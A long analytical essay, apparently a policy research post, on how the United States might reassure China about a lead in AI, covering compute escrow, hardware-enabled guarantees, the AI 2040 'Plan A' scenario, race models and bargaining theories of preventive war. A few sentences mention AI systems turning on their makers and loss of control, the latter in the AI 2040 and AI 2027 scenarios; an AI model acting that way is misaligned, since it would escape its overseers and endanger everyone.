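The most developed idea is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Chips suit this purpose better than money because the leader can use them while they are in escrow. A leader that deposits money will want to know when it gets the money back. If the date is fixed, an aggressive leader can wait until the day after to break its promise. The deposit could instead be returned some years after the leader reached an agreed level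 of AI capability, which would give the rival a limited period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, to stop a dominant leader from taking them back by force. The leader would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment. The arrangement has drawbacks even if everyone behaves well, because the host might cut off access in an unrelated quarrel and foreign spies might find the chips easier to reach.

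How much compute the leader should pledge depends partly on what happens to it if the leader breaks its promise. Suppose the leader has 16 units and the rival has one, roughly the ratio that the Institute for Progress estimates for the top American and Chinese companies, and the leader keeps four of its units abroad as the pledge. If the host destroys them, the leader still has 12 times as much compute as the rival. If the host gives them to the rival, the ratio falls to 12 to five. Handing them over is a much heavier penalty, provided that the rival survives long enough to use the chips, but it also gives the rival a reason to invent a violation.

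Patell and Guest don't know how large an escrow would have to be. An amount large enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible, while an amount that Congress would accept may mean very little to a country with powerful AI. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The first option might keep the deposit from shrinking relative to the gain from dominance, but a deposit that starts at a tenth of that gain would stay at a tenth. As for the second, a government willing to destroy China seems unlikely to be deterred by losing artefacts.

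With active shields, the leading state would instead give up offensive capability. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed these in the 1980s as weapons with built-in limits that let them work only in defence. A state can't strike first with a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack. States already lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, though those locks restrain individuals rather than the whole military.

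China would have to be able to check that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States wasn't building replacements that lacked them. The shields would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal. If the United States had only a few, they could make China less secure by protecting the United States while it attacked with its other weapons.

The shield must also detect attacks reliably. The United States might feed it false evidence of a Chinese attack to unlock it, and China might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A geographical limit is simpler, since the weapon only needs to detect its own location. Patell and Guest imagine an American nuclear missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But it couldn't retaliate against that adversary either, so a state is unlikely to want to put this limit on its whole deterrent.

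Automatic penalties would leave the weapons usable, but a first strike would lock or destroy something valuable, for instance by cutting the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent, since a complaint of serious violations restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty doesn't depend on a foreign host having the courage to act. But a rival could try to fake evidence of a strike to shut down American defences, and the heavier the penalty, the more certain Washington would want to be that this couldn't happen. The leader could also build new systems outside the arrangement, as with every measure that restricts particular machines.

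The measures that bind a dominant leader most firmly therefore also expose it most to error, theft or deception, so a cautious government would probably start with the ones that bind it least.

### How much reassurance an uncertain rival needs

Patell and Guest reply that this is often sufficient. A commitment has to be nearly perfect only if the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to destroy the rival. China may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy China. China may also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case the restraint has to last only until the balance changes.

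Their game gives a threshold. Let *p* be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the leader will exploit it. Staying quiet costs the rival *pL* on average and fighting costs it *c*, so it stays quiet if

*p* ≤ *c*/*L*.

In the two-stage example, *c* is 10 and *L* is 35, measured from the promised 40. The rival therefore stays quiet if it puts the chance of exploitation at 29% or less, which matches the 71% trust it needed in the promise to share.

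Suppose for simplicity that the rival gets its 40 whenever the leader fails to become dominant or chooses not to exploit its dominance. If the rival thinks it 80% likely that a decisive advantage is possible, 80% likely that the leader would then gain it and 80% likely that the leader would use it, the chance of all three is about 51% and the rival attacks. To prevent the attack, the leader only has to lower the last figure to just under 45%. If the rival thought each of the first two only 50% likely, it would not attack even if it were certain that the leader would use the advantage.

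A small escrow can also help. A deposit of 5 will stop a government that values dominance at 3, though not one that values it at 50. If the rival doesn't know which it faces, the deposit lowers *p* a little, and several modest measures together might bring *p* below the threshold.

Patell and Guest use the threshold to show how a change in the leader's type could ruin a promise. That danger seems smaller if the penalty is large enough to restrain an aggressive leader, because it would also restrain a government that became aggressive later. The danger remains if the later government values dominance more than the penalty was set to offset.

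The reply has two weaknesses. First, the threshold falls quickly as exploitation gets worse. If the Chinese government regarded its own destruction as ten times as bad as the example assumes, it would tolerate a chance of less than 3%. Second, China's uncertainty may not last. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank where Guest works, expects China to follow American progress closely and doubts that American security is good enough to prevent this. It also notes that more of China's influential figures than America's appear sceptical about large language models. That scepticism makes China easier to reassure for now, but a series of American breakthroughs could remove it when the leader has the least time to respond.

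### Reassurance without falling behind

Some researchers at RAND think a sudden leap to dominance is unlikely, which would make the problem easier. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and to reach some fields much earlier than others. Scientific discoveries still need testing, and factories still have to make the products. No single moment would then give one country complete control over another.

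Mazarr offers his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, as an alternative to threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also show restraint in how it used new AI capabilities, and the two countries could work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for such promises to be enough on their own, so he adds better intelligence about Chinese progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a large effort to make American society and its AI industry harder to damage.

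Mazarr puts the most weight on a country's ability to withstand an attack. Data centres that are hidden, dispersed and well defended are harder to knock out in a surprise attack, and a country that can keep functioning after an attack can still retaliate. Mazarr argues that this ability to retaliate kept the peace in the Cold War. If both countries had it, a leader would gain less by breaking its promise, so it would not need to pledge as large a penalty.

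Mazarr describes his aim as "staying even in AI progress", which is less ambitious than a lead of one or two years. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* goes further, but by "restraint" it means a whole foreign policy with fewer military commitments. Under that policy, a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security. Neither proposal requires the United States to give up its present lead, but both imply that losing some of it would be tolerable.

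The argument depends on the assumption that progress will be gradual. Mazarr was writing in February 2026, and by September Amodei believed that AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors. If this greatly speeds up progress, the steps may come too fast for either country to adapt. Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold would change the situation, and that governments might act rashly if they merely believed one existed.

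The Rideout strategy is meant to depend less on such forecasts. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In the RAND podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller said that treating the competition as winner-takes-all is dangerous in itself because it draws attention away from keeping the race stable.

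If the United States is confident it could survive a Chinese lead, it has less reason to attack or take reckless risks to stay ahead. That should reassure China somewhat. But stronger American defences don't protect China from the United States, and they could weaken China's deterrent. The Rideout strategy can therefore make it less dangerous for the leader to give up some of its lead, but the rival still needs a commitment it can rely on.

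Any commitment also has to come at the right time. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) warns that committing too early or too late removes options. That is a good reason not to place a large share of American compute abroad while nobody knows whether a decisive advantage is possible. But waiting can also make cheating harder to deter. In RAND's game of mutual restraint, the time left to punish a cheater shrinks as AGI comes to seem close, and only measures that affect what happens after its arrival may still deter cheating. RAND advises states to develop these measures before they need them.

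The United States could set up an escrow early, with a small deposit, and add to it as its lead grew. This would test the host and the rules on violations while mistakes would still do little harm. The later deposits would only be promises, and a government approaching dominance might stop making them. China would at least notice if they stopped, and might still have time to act.

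## The case for letting rivals come close to level

Laws and escrows leave the leader far stronger than its rival, so the rival still has to guess what the leader will want later. A rival with roughly equal AI has much less to guess about, because it can defend itself or retaliate whoever governs the leading state.

In the two-stage example, the rival expects only 5 from a broken promise because by stage two it can no longer do any damage. Suppose the leader lets the rival come close enough that an attack at stage two would still bring the rival 30 and leave the leader with 45. Withholding the promised 40 would then risk a fight, so the leader would rather hand it over and keep 60. It might bargain the rival's share down to a little over 30, but no lower. The leader loses the chance to take 95 once it is dominant, but that chance was never worth much if the rival would have foreseen this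 and attacked.

This is the best argument for giving up much of the lead, because it holds even if neither side is well-meaning. However, it depends on the balance lasting. A rival strong enough to retaliate is also strong enough to threaten, so the leader takes on some of the danger it removes from the rival.

### Capping the gap or dissolving it

A leader can stay ahead but agree to limit its lead, or it can let the rival catch up completely. Limiting the lead requires the leader to give up less and may be enough, because a country doesn't need the best AI to deter an attack. A nuclear power that was several months behind would probably keep its deterrent as long as progress was gradual.

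However, a cap on the lead measured in months offers less protection as progress speeds up. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a gap of seven months would contain nearly six years of progress at today's pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that a small initial lead can quickly become overwhelming if capabilities rise steeply enough. The two countries would have to tighten the cap as research accelerated, or limit the pace of research as well.

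A cap on the lead is also hard to check, because the public gap could be three months while unreleased American models make the real gap five. If both countries could see the same research and worked under the same limits, they would no longer need to measure the gap. But the United States would then have given up its whole lead in AI capability and would have no margin if China had hidden something.

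### Why a tie might be better than winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, that it would give one country a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. If so, rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival, and war would become more likely. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control the technology, and the winner's own democracy might not survive the resulting concentration of power. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* also argues that other countries would react to an American bid for dominance, citing nuclear weapons and the space race as precedents.

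Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to victory and races only because it fears that the other will. Each side in a prisoner's dilemma does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Whether a state should prefer a safe tie to racing depends on how dangerous it is to win. Suppose that sole possession of superintelligence is worth 100 if all goes well and 0 if there is a war or a loss of control, while a safe tie is worth 60. If *d* is the probability of disaster, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 100(1 − *d*), so the tie is better if *d* is above 40%. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers. On these numbers he should prefer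 the tie, while an official who put the danger at 5% should prefer to race.

Even leaders who fear AI may be tempted to cheat, as a commenter pointed out under the announcement of a plan by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project. A state can agree to a limit and then secretly go a little beyond it, gaining some power at a small extra risk. If both states came to see AI as more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. Countries do sometimes keep their commitments out of honour, as another commenter replied, but few governments would stake their survival on a rival's honour, so each country would also need to see what the other was doing.

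### Guarantees built into the chips

Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose building the checks into the hardware. Under their scheme, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, each advanced chip would come in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor that examines the chip's work and can block anything that breaks the rules. The processor would accept new rules only if they carried the agreed cryptographic signatures. Aarne and Petrie discuss using the scheme to preserve a balance of power between states. For example, the rules might limit how much compute each country could use to train its most advanced models.

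A leader that wanted to cap the gap could agree to limit how much of its compute it uses for training. It could keep its larger stock of chips and go on selling services with them, but it couldn't suddenly turn the whole stock towards a push for dominance. Suppose the United States kept 16 times as much compute as China but agreed to use only three times as much for training. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the lead, the part of the lead due to compute would fall from about 13 months to about five. The rules would also have to cover using the remaining chips to run AI researchers, which could speed up progress without any large training run.

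Existing chips don't have the scheme's secure processor, and either country might build a secret factory that leaves it out. Whoever controls the signatures could also gain a good deal of power over other countries' economies. Aarne and Petrie treat both the older chips and the abuse of rule-making power as problems an agreement would have to solve.

### What Plan A would offer China

The most detailed proposal for closing the gap is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Much of the new proposal concerns what the United States and China would let each other see, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised it as slowing everything down. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation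 rather than a forecast, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments will adopt something like it at 5 to 20%.

The United States starts with a significant lead in both capability and compute. In *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the world stops training new models while the two governments negotiate. According to its supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the halt to large-scale research lasts about six months in 2029.

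Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the chip controls in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would let chipmakers sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to the other's factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that both sides could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks it could be ready in one or two years.

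Training would then resume under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use the resulting systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Countries would also limit economic growth to about one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. Alexander justifies this limit by noting that if the two economies started out equal, and the American one grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years. A balance in AI capability alone would therefore not keep the two countries level.

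The largest concession is what Planned Obsolescence calls total research transparency. Anyone could see almost everything that a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run their own experiments on the models. Customer data and model weights would stay protected, so China would learn how to build American models without receiving the models themselves.

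Kokotajlo says openly that the aim is to let other companies and countries catch up, and he expects the slower pace and open research to achieve this. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, companies in several countries have reached the level at which development has paused. The United States still has its AI companies and a share of a much richer world, but under the common ceiling its permitted models are no longer more capable than its rivals'.

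Plan A therefore requires much more than an escrow would. Cotra strongly favours the transparency, because outside scientists could spot dangerous practices without knowing in advance what to ask for. But she says the United States would have to give up a huge part of its lead over China, and that limits on compute would probably shrink the lead further. She expects governments to settle for a narrower system of independent audits, which would reveal less to China but make it harder to tell whether the AI systems were trustworthy.

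*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter halt, which its authors acknowledge would cede the American technological lead. They accept this loss because they think racing is even more dangerous. That is reasonable if they are right about the danger, but a government that doubts the danger would see mainly the loss of its lead.

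### What would happen if the deal collapsed

A slowdown could make a later race worse. Companies would go on building data centres while the deal held, and if it failed they could use all that extra compute at once. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the AI researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Kokotajlo agrees that a renewed race might start with ten or even 100 times as much compute as before the deal.

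In the scenario, each country would destroy the other's newer data centres if the deal broke down, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. To put many of these data centres within the rival's reach, the United States would build in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build in Canada. This is a form of pledging in which the rival can destroy the assets itself instead of relying on a neutral host. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres on such terms.

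The United States would not recover everything it had given up.

| Part of the American lead | While the deal holds | If it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of new models | Same ceiling for both countries | Both can race again |
| Research methods | Open to China and everyone else | China keeps what it has learned |
| Model weights | Protected | American companies keep them |
| Older data centres | Open to Chinese auditors | Meant to survive |
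| Newer data centres | Within China's reach | Destroyed |

Kokotajlo wants both countries to return to roughly where they stood before the deal if it fails. This is a valuable safeguard for the United States, since an advantage in older chips would help it rebuild a lead. But it also brings back part of the commitment problem. Both countries would by then have AI at about the level of the best human experts, and the one with more surviving compute might win a short race from there. If that was the United States, a later American government might be tempted to end the deal on purpose. Evening out the older chips too would reassure China more, but the United States would lose its safeguard.

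The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn raises a different problem in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but a panel of experts would have to judge whether a rival's research had become too dangerous, and they would disagree. A country might also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason. For example, China might decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's did, and that it would come out ahead if both sides lost them.

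The scenario has no formal procedure for settling disputes before they get that far. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they yell at and threaten each other. Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. 1a3orn argues that states are unlikely to expose so much of their economies to a rival without better rules.

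Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even without a better design. That may be true once a deal is in force, but it doesn't answer the objection that governments would be reluctant to sign one.

Cheating could also make the deal fail. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a country which hid 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The hidden share would also shrink as declared compute grew, falling to about 0.15% after a tenfold increase. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they are still quite uncertain. The decade is therefore a rough estimate, and a more efficient training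 method could shorten it.

It is also uncertain how much the two governments could slow the search for such methods. Plan A predicted that companies would invest less in discoveries they would have to publish. But Romeo Dean, who worked on it, has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that regulators could slow this kind of progress by more than half, and suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips instead. Kokotajlo thought this might work at least as well as Plan A, but he worried that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with few others.

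### Whether China would want a tie

Alexander thinks China would accept the deal because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Chinese leaders would also have their own reasons to fear a loss of control. *Plan A* is designed around what the United States should do, but it is also meant to give other countries realistic motives.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead or how the United States and China divide the gains. It argues that the scenario avoids this problem by giving China much of what would make an agreement attractive. That description is fair, but a large sacrifice is meant to make the agreement attractive to China. It is harder to explain why Washington would agree to it.

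China may also think it doesn't need the deal. 1a3orn is unsure whether the American lead will grow or shrink, and lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. China might therefore expect to catch up without opening its data centres to American inspectors. Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken his argument, but added that it would make the United States keener on a deal, since the country falling behind usually has more reason to want one.

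When the American lead is large, China should want a tie, but Washington has little reason to offer one. As the lead shrinks, Washington becomes more willing to agree to a tie and China less willing. Both would accept one only if they were uncertain enough about who would win, or frightened enough of what either of them might build. A commentator Mowshowitz quotes expects China to accept equality but not a deal that preserves American superiority. If he is right, an offer to cap the gap might fail, although it would require the United States to give up less than a tie would.

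Equality in AI might also put China ahead overall. If both countries had the same models, the one with more factories, power plants and robots could probably put them to use faster. China is strong in all of these, so Washington might fear that giving up its AI lead would leave it behind in everything else. Mowshowitz notes that the scenario involves rebalancing things like each country's share of robots. Without such terms, many Americans would see equality in AI as a defeat.

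Another commenter on the scenario pointed out that China's leaders might not want what is good for China. A deal could make ordinary citizens much richer and still weaken the party elite that has to sign it. The reply was that these leaders could lose much more, perhaps even their lives, if the United States won the race. This argument is strong if they believe an American victory is near, but not if they regard AI as just another important technology.

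### When a close race is dangerous

The main objection to letting a rival catch up is that near-equals may race harder and take less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse it is to lose than to win.

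Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader's capability is greater by Δ. To overtake a leader that chooses safety *s*, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of enjoying the victory. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It therefore gives up trying to overtake if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's level of care can be as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap and *e* is the enmity. Below that maximum, the leader can be more careful when the gap is wider or the enmity is lower.

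| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |

If enmity stays the same, halving the gap raises the risk from zero to 50%, and closing it makes disaster certain. This supports Anthropic's claim that a close race undermines safety. But a smaller gap may also reduce enmity, because a country that loses narrowly and keeps its deterrent has less to fear. If the gap and the enmity both halve, the risk stays the same. Capping the gap therefore need not be dangerous if it makes defeat less frightening.

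If the gap closes entirely, the leader has no room for safety, however mild the enmity, so the two sides need rules they can enforce. If inspectors could hold both sides to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk could never exceed 10%, even with no gap between them.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger tends to grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This finding may not count against open research under Plan A, because the teams in their model can't see or limit each other's safety choices. Plan A would let each country see what the other was doing and press for a ban on practices it thought unsafe, so neither could easily get ahead by neglecting safety.

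The model is crude. It has one prize and one winner, and it treats safety only as something that slows a team down, although a company can't sell a system that nobody can control. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, and later Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, have built richer models of technology races between states. *Racing to the Precipice* also gives the laggard no way to attack or sabotage the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their proposal for deterrence on that threat. A large gap that looks safe in the model may therefore be dangerous in practice.

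The order of the steps also matters. If the United States opened its research first and negotiated inspections later, it would create a close race with no enforceable rules. Plan A initially avoids this danger by stopping new training before research becomes open and resuming it only under joint rules. The danger would return if the inspections failed after China had caught up. Even under a successful Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

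## How the risk of a preventive attack depends on the size of the lead

The main reason to give up part of a lead is to avoid a preventive attack, meaning military action or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. If China would never attack, giving up part of the lead would make the United States only slightly safer. The case for doing so therefore depends on how likely an attack is and whether a smaller lead would make it less likely.

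### Why an expected shift in power can cause a war

Most scholars of international relations now regard war as a failure of bargaining. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how this view replaced the older view that states fight because they want victory, and how it became dominant in the field's widely used textbooks.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon uses two gunslingers to show how bargaining can fail even when neither side misjudges the other. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other even once is killed.

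In Fearon's model, no peaceful bargain between two states will hold if a first strike raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the stakes. Suppose that striking first raises the chance from 30% to 60%, while war would cost one side 10% of the stakes and the other 15%. The advantage of 30 percentage points exceeds the combined cost of 25, so at least one side will be tempted to attack under any bargain.

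Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who had strong views about the value of attacking first, had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages leave fewer workable bargains and so make other causes of war worse.

In a preventive war, as in the commitment problem over AI, the danger is further in the future than in the gunslingers' problem. Powell (2006) argued that preventive war and the gunslingers' problem have the same basic cause, a large and rapid shift in power. In the gunslingers' problem, power shifts because a state that bargains instead of striking first gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which makes the opponent stronger.

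For AI, this means that the shift in power China expects matters more than the size of the lead today. American models have been about seven months ahead of Chinese models since 2023, and China has not gone to war over it. But a lead of the same size could become a reason to attack if Chinese leaders thought it would soon give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

### Bargaining over power itself

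The leader could try to prevent this by giving up some of its future power in advance. Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why rising states don't always do so. In his model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods. The rising state, here the leader, makes the offers, and the rival accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory.

Suppose first that they can bargain only over the territory. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the leader's chances of winning a war in the first and second periods, *c* the rival's cost of fighting, and *δ* the weight the rival gives to the second period compared with the first. If neither side minds risk, war is unavoidable when

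*p*₂ > [(1 + *δ*)/*δ*]*p*₁ + [(1 − *δ*)/*δ*]*c*.

If the rival cares equally about both periods, the condition for war becomes *p*₂ > 2*p*₁. A leader with a 40% chance of winning today would face a war if the rival expected that chance to rise above 80%. A smaller shift doesn't lead to war because the leader can compensate the rival now, if necessary by giving it the whole territory for the first period. With AI, the time after one state becomes dominant could be much longer than the time before, and then nothing the leader can hand over in the first period would make up for the rival's losses in the second.

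Chadefaux then lets the two states bargain over the resources that decide who would win, such as weapons or troop positions. War never occurs in this version, however large or rapid the shift in power would have been. The leader gives up some of its future strength, which limits what it can demand later, so the rival no longer has to trust it.

States have often made bargains of this kind. They have created demilitarised zones, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles. India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002. But in one of Chadefaux's examples, the French prime minister ordered his troops on 30 July 1914 to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border, and Germany still declared war on France four days later.

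Chadefaux argues that such bargains can fail because of third parties, opposition at home, or the difficulty of trading one kind of asset for another. All of these could affect a bargain over AI. If the United States weakened itself to reassure China, it would also be weaker against Russia. The basic model assumes that weapons have value only in war, whereas a country that gives up AI chips loses income as well as military strength. Bargaining can also break down when one side cares more about the future than the other, which is quite possible between a president with a four-year term and a party that expects to rule for decades.

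The model is therefore a reason to think that giving up some of the lead could prevent a war, provided both sides know the facts and the leader can bear the loss. It doesn't show how much the leader should give up.

### How large the sacrifice would have to be

Adding one term to the threshold from Patell and Guest's game gives a rough answer. Let *D* be the share of the gains from AI that the rival expects to lose if the leader exploits its dominance, and *b* the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the leader will do so. The leader gives up a fraction *s* of the coming shift in power. Staying quiet then costs the rival *b*(1 − *s*)*D* on average, and fighting costs it *c*. An attack pays when

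*b*(1 − *s*)*D* > *c*.

To remove the motive, the leader has to give up at least

*s* = 1 − *c*/(*bD*).

In the two-stage example, *D* is 0.35 and *c* is 0.10. If war were more destructive and left the rival with 20 rather than 30, *c* would be 0.20. The table gives the smallest sufficient sacrifice for each value of *c*. The numbers are illustrative.

| Rival's belief that the leader will exploit it | Sacrifice required if *c* = 0.20 | Sacrifice required if *c* = 0.10 |
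|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 71% |
| 80% | 29% | 64% |
| 57% | None | 50% |
| 40% | None | 29% |
| 28% | None | None |

Lowering China's belief reduces how much the United States has to give up. If laws, inspections or an escrow lowered that belief from 100% to 80%, the United States could keep another 14% of the shift in the more destructive case. At 57%, the United States wouldn't have to give up anything.

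Giving up too little can leave the leader worse off than giving up nothing. If the rival is certain that the leader will exploit it and the leader gives up 30% of the shift, the rival still expects to lose 0.245 by waiting but only 0.20 by fighting, so it attacks. The leader then has to fight with part of its advantage gone.

The leader won't know exactly where the threshold lies. Suppose it thinks that the rival's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, and that the rival is certain it will be exploited. Giving up the first 14% of the shift then has no effect on the chance of an attack. Each further concession lowers that chance, which falls to about 50% when the leader has given up 43% of the shift and to zero at 71%.

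The formula also assumes that an attack would certainly succeed. If it had only a 50% chance of stopping the shift, the rival would avoid an average loss of 0.175 by attacking but lose 0.20 in the attack itself. Even a rival certain that it would be exploited would then do better not to attack. Protecting data centres, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, can therefore reduce the risk of one just as giving up part of the lead can.

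The weakest assumption is that the leader can calculate *D* from the size of its lead. Nobody knows how to convert months of lead into the share of the gains a rival would lose. If the loss grew in proportion to the lead, a leader seven months ahead could cut it by 43% by giving up three months. But the loss might stay small until the leader was, say, 18 months ahead and able to disarm the rival's nuclear forces, and then become very large. In that case, giving up three months would achieve little for a leader seven months ahead but could remove most of the danger for one 20 months ahead. Faster AI progress would change the lead at which the loss jumped.

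### How much a nuclear-armed rival has to lose

Fearon now doubts that AI would shift power nearly as much as many people fear. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a country that can destroy some of its cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

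To escape this problem, the leader would need a nearly perfect first strike or defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a full rehearsal. The rival could add decoys, or choose its plans at random so that intelligence could not reveal them in advance. If missile defence became very good, the rival could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the leader's territory before a war began.

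Nuclear weapons also limit what the leader could demand without invading. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. China would probably accept a very high risk to save its government. If this protection reduced *D* from 0.35 to 0.15, a war costing 0.20 would not be worthwhile for China even if it were certain of being exploited.

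Fearon's argument about conquest is persuasive, but China could still lose in other ways. A dominant United States might take most of the gains from AI, or gain an advantage in disputes over territory that matters less to China than its own survival. Fearon also accepts that AI could weaken a country's existing nuclear forces until it adapted them, and that the resulting arms race would create further dangers.

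Chinese leaders might also disagree with him. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. China might attack if it thought the United States was about to attempt a first strike, even if that strike could never work.

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when neither side can tell how close the other is. Slowing down would prolong this period unless the two countries let each other see what they were doing. Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage takes nearly the opposite view because he thinks fast competition leads developers to neglect safety and security. Both favour more openness, and a leader can reveal more about its AI without giving its rival the models.

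### When RAND expects an attack

The most direct study of the risk is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It examines three scenarios for how the race to AGI might lead to preventive war and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

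The study considers what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. These factors match the terms of the threshold quite closely. The expected shift determines *D*, and a leader who thinks conflict is inevitable will have a high *b*. According to a passage from the study quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to come quickly and to give whoever builds AGI first a lasting advantage.

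Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that experts who explain AGI's importance to governments may be making war more likely, because leaders who take AGI seriously are more likely to attack. Politicians may also raise the risk. Trump's remarks about winning the race give China a reason to expect a large and permanent loss, and he could stop making them without giving up any of the lead.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is probably because a country that already has AGI can use it to plan the attack and defend itself afterwards, whereas the country behind has to attack a stronger opponent. The finding matters for how much of its lead the leader should give up, because it makes the leader the more likely attacker.

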